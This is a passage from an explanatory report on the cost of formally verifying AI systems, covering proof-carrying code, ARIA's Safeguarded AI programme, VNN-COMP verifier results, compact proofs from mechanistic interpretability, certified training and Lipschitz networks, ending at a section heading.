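Finding a statement that passes all three checks can be very hard for a complicated program, but that is the producer's job. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark compares it to finding a needle in a haystack, which is much harder than confirming that it is a needle. He says a checker can be written in 300 lines of Python, though the time it takes to run grows with the length of the proof. Ordinary programs usually don't need the enormous proofs that some neural networks may need, because the programmer had some reason to think the program would work and the proof can follow that reason.

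The overhead also depends on how often someone has to find a proof. Suppose people use a model a trillion times and every output needs its own proof. If finding each proof takes 1,000 queries' worth of computation and checking it takes a hundredth of a query's worth, finding them all takes 10¹⁵ queries' worth and checking them all takes 10¹⁰. Training in our example took 10¹¹, so the overhead ratio is 0.1 for a user who only checks proofs, but about 10,000 if we include the producer's work. A shield avoids this repeated work because one computation covers every later decision.

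Tegmark and Omohundro would extend proof-carrying code to hardware, so that drones, laboratory machines and AI chips would not act or run a program without a valid proof. Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect the programs to be neural networks, which they consider far too messy to verify easily. Instead, neural networks would discover algorithms, and AI systems would then rewrite these as ordinary code with proofs. In his talk, Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent networks can export a larger share of their knowledge this way.

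### What people and AI systems spend on proofs

The standard example of a proof written by people is the one for seL4, a microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system). In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported that the kernel had about 8,700 lines of C code and its proof about 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of code. Designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, including 9 for tools and methods that later projects could reuse. The proof therefore took about nine times as much labour as the kernel, or five times as much without the reusable part, which is a heavy burden but not several orders of magnitude more.

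AI systems can now write some proofs themselves. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs that a computer could check, a task they call vericoding. For most tasks, a model had five attempts, and it saw the checker's error messages after each failure. The benchmark had more than 2,000 tasks each in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Dafny and Verus pass much of the proof to automatic solvers, while in Lean the author has to build it step by step.

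| Language | Solved by the best single model | Solved by at least one of the nine |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

The models rarely had trouble writing the program and mostly failed at the proof. But proof-writing was improving fast. On an older set of 782 tasks that supply the program and leave only the proof to complete, the best model's success rate rose from 68 per cent in June 2024 to 89 per cent about a year later.

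These searches took little computation compared with training a large model. Nine models made up to five attempts each, so each task took at most 45 attempts. If an attempt produces 10,000 tokens (pieces of text) and each token takes one run of the model, that is at most 450,000 runs per task. Together, the models solved 27 per cent of the Lean tasks, so each success took at most about 1.7 million runs, including failed attempts. Training the model in our example took the equivalent of 10¹¹ runs.

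But most of these tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code. A kernel the size of seL4 would make 87 pieces of 100 lines each, and at the Dafny success rate about 16 would still lack a proof. Somebody would also have to prove that the pieces work together. Bursuc and colleagues found that longer solutions failed more often. On arithmetic with very large numbers, where the models had ten attempts, at least one model solved 48 per cent of the Dafny tasks but only 5 per cent of the Verus tasks.

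They also checked a sample of the successes by hand. About 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak, and another 15 per cent were poor translations of the original. So in roughly a quarter of cases, the proof was valid but didn't establish what was originally intended.

Later work has moved towards larger programs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses the same benchmark alongside Dalek Bench, where a model has to complete or repair Lean proofs that depend on the rest of a code repository. This task is closer to what a project like seL4 requires.

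### The Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI, a British programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is probably the largest public test of these ideas. David Dalrymple, the first-named author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, launched it. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in areas such as energy grids under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that people should use powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers".

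The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains why he cancelled a strand of machine-learning research that would have taught AI systems to use the programme's tools. General-purpose models had improved so quickly that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. Nora Ammann, who has taken over from Dalrymple as director, reports in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the programme moved the £18 million for that strand into tools for modelling and proof. She also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027.

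ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's total funding as £59 million. Of this, £22 million goes to eight projects that test whether AI can help prove the security of production-grade software and hardware, including code on millions of Android devices. ARIA dropped a planned second round of funding for systems that control physical processes, but existing projects on such systems will run to completion.

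Ammann points out that seL4 withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board, but acknowledges that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with system size. The programme is betting that AI will change this, and its new projects should provide better evidence than 100-line tasks.

### Objections about cost

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the popular program-testing library Hypothesis, supports formal verification as one approach among several but thinks its advocates promise too much. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. Treating the model's rounded numbers as exact real numbers would simplify the proof, but he says the conclusions would be irrelevant to the actual model.

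This objection is about the cost of verifying weights. Omohundro largely accepts it for transformers and says it is the reason to put a gatekeeper between the network and the world. The network can perform any computation, as long as it provides a proof with its solution.

Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that explicit software can compete with machine learning at the things machine learning does best. This doubt counts against Tegmark's plan to replace networks with verified code, because the replacement could perform worse. It applies less to a gatekeeper, which leaves the network in place. But a gatekeeper blocks every action that comes without a proof. If the network can find proofs for only half of its useful actions, the developer loses the other half. Nobody has measured this loss for a general-purpose AI system, and Tegmark's conjecture about exporting knowledge is also untested.

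Hatfield-Dodds also objects to some advocates' proposal to build only tools that answer questions and don't act on their own. He argues that anyone can turn such a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers. A gatekeeper would have to control the machines that carry out those answers, which is why Tegmark and Omohundro want proof-checking built into the hardware.

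### Objections about what the proof covers

The more serious objection is that a proof applies to a model of the world, and the model may be wrong. For example, engineers formally verified properties of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed or that a transistor wouldn't fail.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an earlier version of the objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. He doubted that a proof based on current physics would still be relevant after the next revision of physics. He also suspected that any design people could prove safe would need an infeasible amount of computation.

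DNA synthesis is the most disputed example. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that AI systems for biochemical design would not synthesise anything unless it was provably safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds says this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because we don't even know what much of the genetic material in our own bodies does. Omohundro replies that they never meant the machine to work out which sequences are harmless. A biosafety board would list the permitted ones, and the proof would only have to show that the machine can't make anything else.

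That is a much easier property to prove, and it would prevent an AI system from ordering an unlisted virus. But it relies on the board to judge what is harmless, and it stops researchers from making new sequences until the board approves them. It is also narrower than the proposal in the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, where Dalrymple and colleagues imagine a system that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses is below a set limit. That system would need a model of how molecular structure relates to disease.

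Dalrymple and colleagues offer three replies to the general objection. One is that the guarantee can allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a million, this is 99.9 per cent over a thousand steps but only 37 per cent over a million. Even if the proof is perfect, nearly all the remaining risk may come from the world model, and somebody still has to estimate ε.

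One proposal is to model people and other things that are hard to predict by allowing a range of behaviour instead of predicting a single outcome. The shield used this kind of model for the slippery road. The range has to be narrow enough to leave the system something useful to do, because if the model allowed the car to slide any distance, the only safe action would be never to move.

Their second reply is that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is a reasonable argument that such models can exist, but not that people could inspect them or use them in a proof, since the knowledge might be spread across a network's weights. Verification also requires a more reliable model than an attack does, because the verifier's model has to be right about every plan it approves, while an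 attacker needs only one plan that works.

They also reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit so that regulators and the public can challenge them. They are right, and this is an advantage over an informal judgement that a system seems safe. But a proof based on a model can't account for things the engineers left out of it, whereas a test drive on a real road exposes the car to them. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want someone to keep monitoring the system in use for signs that the world model is wrong.

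## Measured costs of verifying networks that were trained in the ordinary way

A filter doesn't verify the network behind it, so where a filter isn't enough, someone has to prove properties of the network's weights. The hardness theorems don't establish how much work this takes for the networks that training produces. The largest public set of measurements comes from VNN-COMP, a yearly competition in which research groups run their verifiers on the same networks.

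### How the competition works

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the round held in July 2026. Each test, called an instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The verifier has to prove that the property holds for every input in a stated range or find an input that violates it. The organisers ran all the verifiers on rented cloud machines of equal price, most of which had one graphics processor. A correct answer of either kind earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and running out of time earned nothing. Whoever proposed a set of instances also chose the time limits, which averaged between 20 seconds and 20 minutes in the main track.

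That track had 3,373 instances on 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94 per cent, proving 1,982 properties and finding violations of 1,182. It uses straight-line bounds on each unit, like those in the 40-input example, and splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. A deliberately simple entry that never splits proved 544 properties, so at least a quarter of the properties the winner proved could be proved without splitting.

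The competition grew from eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to thirteen tools in 2026. Two researchers built the 2026 runner-up in two months with an AI coding agent, and it solved 3,108 instances. The labour needed to build a verifier, which is also part of V, seems to be falling quickly.

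The 94 per cent figure isn't a fair estimate for ordinary networks. Nearly a third of the instances use text classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters. Some of the other networks were built directly from 3SAT formulas, without any training. For some image networks, the proposers removed the images that were easiest to settle. Many networks were also trained to be robust or easy to verify. A few sets are more informative individually, and the table gives the winner's results on them.

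| Set of networks | Training | Parameters | Inputs | Average limit | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | ordinary | 13,000 | 5 | 2 min | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | ordinary | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 6 min | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Image generators joined to a checking network | ordinary | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 17 min | 8 | 12 | 1 |
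| Small image classifiers (CORA) | one third ordinary | 575,000–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 30 s | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Larger image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | for verification | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |

"Ordinary" here means that the proposers describe no special training for robustness or proof. Katz and colleagues worked on the same collision-avoidance networks in 2017, when verifying a property took from seconds to days and some attempts never finished. Three of the tools now settle each of the 186 instances within two minutes, so each tool needs at most about six hours for all 45 networks, or about eight minutes per network.

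The number of inputs seems to matter more than the number of parameters. The winner solved 20 of the 21 instances on the image generators, some of which have tens of millions of parameters but only five inputs. It left 28 of the 180 CORA instances unsolved, although those networks are much smaller. The comparison is rough because the time limit for CORA was far shorter. Still, the results fit the theorem by Froese and colleagues, in which the number of inputs appears in the exponent.

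In the CORA set, 127 of the 180 properties were false. The results aren't separated by training method, so we can't tell how many of those were for ordinary networks. But across the whole set, false properties were a bigger obstacle than slow proofs, as they were for KataGo.

These times also leave out part of V, because a tool that answers "holds" doesn't have to supply a certificate. The fourth-placed tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one such answer. Ladner and colleagues name compulsory proofs as a long-term goal.

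### Stability around one input

In most of the image instances, the property to be verified is local robustness. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) defines a network as robust around an input if every input within a small distance ε of it gives nearly the same output. For a classifier, this usually means the highest-scoring class stays the same.

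Such a proof covers a tiny share of the possible inputs. In one of the competition's image sets, each image consists of 3,072 numbers, which we can scale to lie between 0 and 1, and each number may change by up to 1/255 in either direction. The allowed images fill a box with sides of 2/255, which takes up (2/255)³⁰⁷², or about 10⁻⁶⁴⁶⁸, of the whole input space. Proofs for ten thousand images would raise that share to about 10⁻⁶⁴⁶⁴.

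Nearly all of the remaining space is visual noise that no camera would produce, so the fraction overstates how much a developer is missing. Cordeiro and colleagues say a specification should cover only the inputs a network will receive in operation, but usually nobody can define that set precisely. The common substitute is a small region around each training example, and a training set can have hundreds of millions of examples. An attacker can also choose an input outside all of those regions.

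Each proof takes less work in a small box because most ReLUs can't change state there. Suppose a unit's incoming sum is 0.5 at the original image and can move by at most 0.1 within the box. The unit is always active in the box, so the verifier never has to split on it. Over all possible images, the same sum might range from −3 to 3, so the verifier may have to consider both states. If 20 units are undecided in the small box and 2,000 are undecided over the whole space, the worst-case number of cases rises from about a million to 2²⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰².

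One set in the competition uses a program called Relusplitter to make instances harder to prove. It rewrites a network to have more undecided units while computing exactly the same function, and the property to be proved stays the same. Two networks with identical outputs can therefore have different overhead ratios.

Local robustness also can't hold for every input. A classifier that recognises both cats and dogs has to switch from one answer to the other somewhere, and it isn't robust at that point. So a guarantee for all inputs needs a different property.

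Some properties in the competition do cover a whole space of inputs. For one set of 12 networks, the verifier must determine whether a safety condition for a controlled machine holds in every state within fixed bounds. The winner proved the condition for six networks and found violations for the other six. The machines' states have only two to six dimensions and the networks have at most about 4,000 parameters, so these problems are close to the size that even a grid can handle.

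### An overhead ratio for a small image classifier

Ladner and colleagues don't report how long the networks took to train, and no published source seems to give both training and verification times for the ordinary image classifiers. An estimate therefore needs an assumption about training.

One of the CORA networks reads handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection with 10,000 test images. It has seven layers of 250 ReLUs and about 575,000 parameters. Suppose that ordinary training takes ten minutes on the machine that runs the verifier, and that the verifier uses its full 30 seconds on every test image. Then:

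- verification takes 10,000 × 30 = 300,000 seconds, or about 83 hours;
- training takes 600 seconds;
- the overhead ratio is 300,000/600 = 500.

If training takes an hour, the ratio is 83. Both figures are upper limits for this procedure, because the verifier finishes many images early. The ratio is also proportional to the number of images the developer wants to certify. If training takes ten minutes, it would be 1 for 20 images and 3,000 for the 60,000 training images. Even after trying to certify all 60,000, the developer would know only about small neighbourhoods of those images, and some attempts would end without an answer.

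We have better timing data for six networks that their developer trained for certification. Konstantin Kaulen, who contributed them to the competition, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network and stopped each attempt after 1,000 seconds. Of the 60,000 attempts, 2,994 timed out without an answer, after using 832 hours (nearly 35 days) in total. On the worst network, 14 per cent of attempts timed out, which took almost 17 days. A small share of difficult inputs can therefore account for most of the computation, even in networks trained to make verification easier.

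### Proofs built on an understanding of the weights

The competition's general-purpose verifiers can be used without understanding how a network does its task. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether that understanding can shorten a proof. The Alignment Research Center funded the work, which predates most of the center's results on mechanistic estimates.

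Researchers trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and report the largest. Ordinary training took less than an hour on one processor and used 384,000 random sequences, about 2.3 per cent of the 64⁴ (16.8 million) possible. Each model has one attention step and 8,320 parameters. On average, the models are right on 99.92 per cent of all possible sequences.

The models all learned roughly the same method. The attention step gives each number in the sequence a weight, which is multiplied by about 3.4 each time the number increases by 1. The model then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights. If the sequence contains one 40 and otherwise only much smaller numbers, the 40 gets almost all the weight. If it contains one 40 and three 39s, the 40 gets only about 53 per cent. Sequences are therefore difficult when they contain other numbers close to the largest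 one.

Gross and colleagues wanted to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy over all possible sequences. Such a bound is weaker than a worst-case guarantee because it allows some wrong answers. Unlike a test score, it doesn't depend on which sequences happen to be sampled.

The brute-force proof runs the model on every sequence and counts the right answers. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding.

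What they call the cubic proof replaces most of these runs with an argument about averages. The attention step produces a weighted average of contributions from the numbers in the sequence, and a weighted average can't be worse than its worst ingredient. Take the sequence 5, 17, 40, 9, where the last number matters separately because the model gives its answer at that position. If the model is right on all the sequences that mix 40 and 9 with copies of 5, and on all those that mix 40 and 9 with copies of 17, it must also be right on this one. (The actual theorem treats the effect of position separately and assumes the worst.)

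The proof therefore needs to cover only combinations of the largest number, the last number and one other number. There are about 87,000 such combinations, and each needs a few checks for different numbers of copies. The vocabulary size here is 64, and the work grows with its cube.

The shortest proofs avoid even this list by using more of what the researchers had learned about the weights. For example, a single pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention, almost entirely determines the table of attention scores for all pairs of numbers. The table's main component is about 620 times as large as the next. A proof can use that pattern and put a limit on the error from everything else.

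| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (about 10¹⁴) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Best kind of sub-cubic proof | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, without regrouping shared terms | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Simplified attention and direct path | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| The same, with a cruder limit on the error | 2²² (about 4 million) | 0.0003% |

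The accuracies are averages over the 151 models, and the operation counts are rounded to powers of two. The direct path is the part of the model that carries the last number to the output without passing through attention.

### Why the shorter proofs prove less

A short proof saves work by assuming the worst about each part separately, as interval arithmetic does, even if the worst cases can't happen together. Suppose the margin by which the right answer wins is f + g, and both depend on the same number y. If y = 0, then f = 0 and g = 5, and if y = 1, then f = 5 and g = 0. The margin is always 5, but a proof that minimises f and g separately gets 0 + 0 = 0 and can't show that the right answer wins.

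The regrouping in the table repairs much of this damage by moving the part of g that depends on y into f before taking the minimum. In the example, this puts the whole margin into one term and recovers the 5. On the real models, it raised the proved accuracy from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent with about the same number of operations.

Some sub-cubic proofs also do not cover sequences in which another number is too close to the largest. A proof that excluded every sequence containing a number one to four below the largest would leave out 23 per cent of all sequences, even if the model got them all right.

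The most serious difficulty is that small errors add up. The table of attention scores is a product of several matrices. Each matrix has one main pattern plus a remainder that looks like noise, and in the real model the remainders mostly cancel. A proof that simplifies each matrix separately can't rely on that cancellation, so it has to allow for the worst possible combination. For example, 10,000 random errors of +1 or −1 typically add up to about 100, but their worst-case sum is 10,000. When Gross and colleagues simplified the matrices one by one, the resulting error bound was orders of magnitude above the actual error, so the proof established almost nothing.

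They suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why the noise cancels. A proof would then have to multiply everything out, which is the work it was meant to avoid. They suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with typical-case ones, as mechanistic estimates do.

Understanding the model still improved the bound when the length of the proof stayed the same. Models whose attention scores were closer to the single pattern generally got better bounds from the proofs that relied on it. The theorems behind the proofs hold for any weights in this kind of model, but they give a good bound only if the model works the way the researchers think it does.

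### How the ratio changes with longer sequences

We can estimate the overhead ratio for these models by counting operations, without guessing at training time. One run on four numbers takes about 51,000 multiplications and additions. Training on 384,000 examples, at three runs per example, therefore takes 384,000 × 3 × 51,000, or about 6 × 10¹⁰ operations. The cubic proof takes 34 million operations, so its overhead ratio is about 0.0006.

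For brute force it is safer to compare queries. The proof runs the model 16.8 million times and training takes the equivalent of about 1.15 million runs, so the ratio is about 15. (The operation count for brute force in the table is more than a hundred times a plain count for that many runs. If the researchers' method of counting inflates the cubic figure too, the true ratio for that proof is even lower.)

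Gross and colleagues tested another 604 models, including some trained on longer sequences. The ratios below assume that each model was trained on 384,000 sequences, whatever their length.

| Numbers in the sequence | Ratio for brute force | Ratio for the cubic proof | Accuracy the cubic proof gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 0.0006 | 95.3% |
| 5 | 900 | 0.0009 | 94.1% |
| 10 | 10¹² | 0.002 | 91.4% |
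| 20 | 10³⁰ | 0.002 | 88.4% |

Lengthening the input from 4 to 20 numbers multiplies the number of possible inputs by 10²⁹, but the cubic proof takes only about 16 times as many operations and finishes in under two minutes. The accuracy it proves falls by about seven percentage points. This is the clearest measured evidence that the ratio of proof compute to training compute need not grow enormously as inputs become more complex.

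But these figures cover only the computation. Researchers first had to work out how the models operate, then devise 102 proof strategies and prove the theorems behind them. They could reuse the strategies on hundreds of models of the same kind, which reduces the labour per model, but a different task would need a new analysis. They also left the difference between exact and rounded arithmetic for later work.

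An accuracy bound below 100 per cent is also not enough for safety if a single failure could be catastrophic. For sequences of four numbers, the cubic proof doesn't establish whether the model is right on about 790,000 of them. A developer could run the model on all of these with about 70 per cent as many queries as training took, and would find that a typical model gets around 13,000 wrong. For sequences of 20 numbers, more than 10³⁵ remain, too many for any computer to run the model on.

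### The distance from frontier models

Work on larger language models has so far produced much weaker guarantees. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, still predicts the same next word-piece after small changes to the input's numerical representation. At one size of change, the method certified 40 per cent of 50 samples. However, it relies on a safety factor chosen by experiment. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54 per cent, but testing exposed some false certificates. With a factor of 2, 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model found none, which is encouraging evidence but not a proof.

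Gross and colleagues planned to extend the work on compact proofs to transformers with ReLU layers that learn modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which treats compact proofs as a way to judge explanations of networks, cites two later papers that use the method. This work is still far from a proof about a general-purpose language model.

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. That is about 1,300 times as many as the largest network in VNN-COMP, an image classifier with 138 million, and 21 million times as many as the models that find the largest of four numbers. This comparison uses an old model because developers of current frontier models mostly don't publish their sizes.

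Nobody has tested the methods at the relevant scale. We can't infer the overhead ratio there from this distance alone, because training also takes more computation as models grow. If a proof for GPT-3 could follow the cubic formula, with a vocabulary of about 50,000 word-pieces and an input of 2,048 of them, it would take roughly 4 × 10²¹ operations, or around 1 per cent of the computation used to train GPT-3. No such proof exists, since the formula applies to a one-layer model that does one simple task. But the calculation shows that a large vocabulary and a long input don't by themselves make a proof computationally impractical.

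The formula applies only if somebody understands the network, and the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard that is. Gross and colleagues could explain a model with 8,320 parameters well enough to prove things about it, while ARC still can't explain the 432-parameter network in AlgZoo. The difference seems to be how simple the learned method is. A language model has learned many methods and has dozens of layers through which small errors can compound. Gross and colleagues consider it an open question whether their approach can scale to such models.

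## What it costs to train or build a network so that it is easy to verify

A developer who can't explain a trained network can instead try to train one that is easy to verify. Christiano's counterexample depends on being able to do this without losing the behaviour the developer wanted. Researchers have tested the idea mostly on image classifiers, where they nearly always try to prove that small changes to an input won't change the network's answer. These proofs can take very little computation, but the networks usually make more mistakes than networks trained in the usual way.

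### Putting the worst case into the loss

In certified training, the loss measures how wrong the network could be anywhere in a small box around an example, not just at the example itself. The usual way to calculate this is interval arithmetic, which according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) is at the core of all recent leading methods:

1. The program draws a box around each training image, for example by letting every number in it change by up to 2/255.
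2. It pushes the box through the network layer by layer, which gives a range for each output.
3. At the output, the program takes the lowest possible score for the right class and the highest possible score for each wrong class, and computes the loss from these.
4. It adjusts the weights to lower that loss.

Suppose a training example is x = 1, the box runs from 0.8 to 1.2, and the network is right whenever ReLU(w₁x) − ReLU(w₂x) is positive. If w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 2, the output equals x throughout the box, so the network is right everywhere in it. But interval arithmetic shows only that the first term is at least 2.4 and the second at most 2.4, so it can't prove the output is positive. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, the network computes the same function, but interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0.8, which proves the network is right throughout the box.

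Ordinary training doesn't favor the second network, because the two give identical outputs. Certified training adjusts the weights to raise the bound, 0.8w₁ − 1.2w₂. One step might change the weights from 3 and 2 to 3.4 and 1.4, which raises the bound from 0 to 1.04. Over many steps, certified training removes the cancellations that interval arithmetic can't account for.

Training a network to be easy to verify also leaves the verifier with fewer cases to split. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) compared the main methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes. In the certified networks, only about 1 to 3.5 per cent of the ReLUs could switch between active and inactive within a box of half-width 2/255.

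Interval bounds have so far worked best for training, even though they are the loosest. Mao and colleagues cite evidence that tighter bounds make the loss jump or vary erratically as the weights change, so gradient descent has difficulty reducing it.

### The price in training time and accuracy

The table gives results from the same comparison for a seven-layer network with over ten million parameters. Certified accuracy is the share of 10,000 test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that changing each number in the image by up to 2/255 cannot change the answer.

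| Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certified by intervals alone | Training (hours) | Verification (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.3% | – | – | – | – |
| Adversarial | 88.7% | about 0 | – | 7.8 | – |
| Intervals on the whole box | 67.5% | 56.0% | 54.2% | 3.3 | 36 |
| Intervals on a small box (SABR) | 77.9% | 63.6% | 12.1% | 6.7 | 44 |
| Attacks mixed with intervals (MTL-IBP) | 78.8% | 64.4% | 0.6% | 10 | 75 |

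SABR searches for a bad input and then computes interval bounds only for a small box around it. MTL-IBP adds the loss on an attacked input to the interval loss. Neither method reliably covers all the allowed inputs during training, but the verifier covers them afterwards.

Attacks failed to fool the adversarially trained network on 72.4 per cent of the test images, but the verifier, given 1,000 seconds per image, certified none of the first ten. Making the network robust to known attacks reduced its ordinary accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. Training with MTL-IBP, which also makes that robustness provable, reduced it by another 9.9 points.

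Mao and colleagues give no measured time for ordinary training, but they estimate that training on a batch of examples takes twice as long with intervals. Ordinary training would then take about 1.7 hours. For MTL-IBP, the extra training and the verification together take about 83 hours, so the overhead ratio is about 50. The ratio is about 23 for the network trained with intervals on the whole box.

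Most of that second figure comes from running the full verifier, which adds little. Interval arithmetic alone certifies 54.2 per cent of the images, and the full verifier raises this to 56.0. An interval check takes about two queries per image, or 20,000 for the test set, while ordinary training takes about 24 million (160 passes through 50,000 images, at three queries each). If a developer stops after the interval check, the overhead ratio is therefore about 1, nearly all of it from the slower training. But this network gets almost a third of its answers wrong.

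The choice is between a network that is easy to verify and a more accurate one that needs a long search to verify. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) describes certified training as computationally demanding in any case, partly because the bounds are so loose early on. Training usually starts with a box of zero width and widens it gradually, which adds passes.

Better tuning has reduced the loss of accuracy a little. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) searched for good settings with 300 training runs per method on each task. On CIFAR-10, their best trade-off for SABR reached 82.0 per cent ordinary accuracy and 64.1 per cent certified accuracy. The verifier took about 50 seconds per image on average for the SABR and MTL-IBP networks. They also found that the usual scores are too high, because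 researchers choose settings by their results on the test images. Choosing settings on separate images gave worse results.

How much accuracy a developer loses depends heavily on the task and on how much each input value may change. For handwritten digits whose pixel values may each change by up to 0.1, the best certified networks classify about 99.2 per cent of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5 per cent for ordinary training, and verifiers certify 98.5 per cent. For CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, accuracy on unaltered images falls to about 54 per cent and certified accuracy to 35 per cent. Kaulen and colleagues report only marginal progress on these larger changes since researchers first used interval training.

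It is also unclear whether the method can work for much deeper networks, because interval bounds get looser with every layer. *Position* (2025) judges that both intervals and tighter relaxations need too much time and memory to be feasible for complex architectures.

### Networks with a built-in speed limit

The grid count assumed a known limit on how fast a model's output can change. Some developers build such a limit into the network. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d never moves the output by more than L × d. Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each coordinate.

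Suppose a classifier with L = 1 gives an image a score of 3.1 for "cat" and 2.4 for "dog", and every other score is lower. The margin is 0.7. The smallest change that closes it lowers the "cat" score by 0.35 and raises the "dog" score by 0.35, which moves the scores by √(0.35² + 0.35²), or about 0.495. Since the scores can't move further than the input does, no change to the image smaller than that can turn the answer into "dog". In general, the certified radius is the margin divided by (√2 × L). This is a special case of a theorem in *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) that covers several kinds of distance.

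The verifier needs only the scores the network already computes, so the certificate takes essentially no extra computation. It is also available for every new input at run time, while the verifiers above check a fixed list of images.

It is hard to find a small L. Computing a network's exact constant is NP-hard, as *LiST* (2026) notes, so developers multiply the constants of its layers instead. If seven layers each have a constant of 3, the product is 2,187, and the certified radius in the example shrinks to about 0.0002. Scaling down the scores doesn't help, because it reduces the margin by the same factor as L.

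Lipschitz networks use layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1. An orthogonal matrix, for example, rotates or reflects its input without changing any lengths, so the product of the layers' constants stays at 1 however many such layers there are. Training has to produce large margins within this limit.

Keeping the matrices orthogonal used to slow training down. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) reduced the extra work to at most five matrix multiplications per update, plus a more thorough correction after each pass through the data. They trained networks with one and two billion parameters, which appear to be the largest Lipschitz networks so far. The table compares them with BRONet, a leading network from 2025, on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes.

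| Network | Parameters | Minutes per training pass | Radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 86 million | 10.5 | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 8.9 | 36/255 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 17.8 | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 17.8 | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The times are for a machine with eight H100 graphics processors. With additional synthetic training images, BRONet reached 52.3 per cent ordinary accuracy and 40.7 per cent certified accuracy, so the advantage of the larger networks comes partly from data.

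A radius of 36/255 is small. It lets an attacker change one colour value by 36 of its 255 brightness steps, or all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by about two thirds of a step each.

An ordinary network with 25 million parameters can get nearly 80 per cent of ImageNet right. One way to measure how far LipNeXt falls short is to estimate how much more training it would need to catch up. Doubling it from one to two billion parameters added 1.1 points at the smaller radius. If every further doubling added as much, reaching 80 per cent would take about 21 more doublings. Two networks are far too few to establish a trend, but the calculation shows how a certificate that takes no computation could still have an enormous overhead ratio once V includes lost performance.

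On the easier CIFAR-10 task, however, developers could recover much of the lost accuracy with more training. LipNeXt's ordinary accuracy rose from 81.5 per cent with 64 million parameters to 92.7 per cent with 512 million and extra synthetic images. Its certified accuracy at radius 36/255 rose from 71.2 to 81.7 per cent.

Hu and colleagues had to leave out attention, the central component of transformers, because it has no straightforward Lipschitz bound. They replaced it with an operation that shifts features between neighbouring positions in the image. Nobody seems to have shown that a language model built this way would be competitive.

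### Voting over noisy copies

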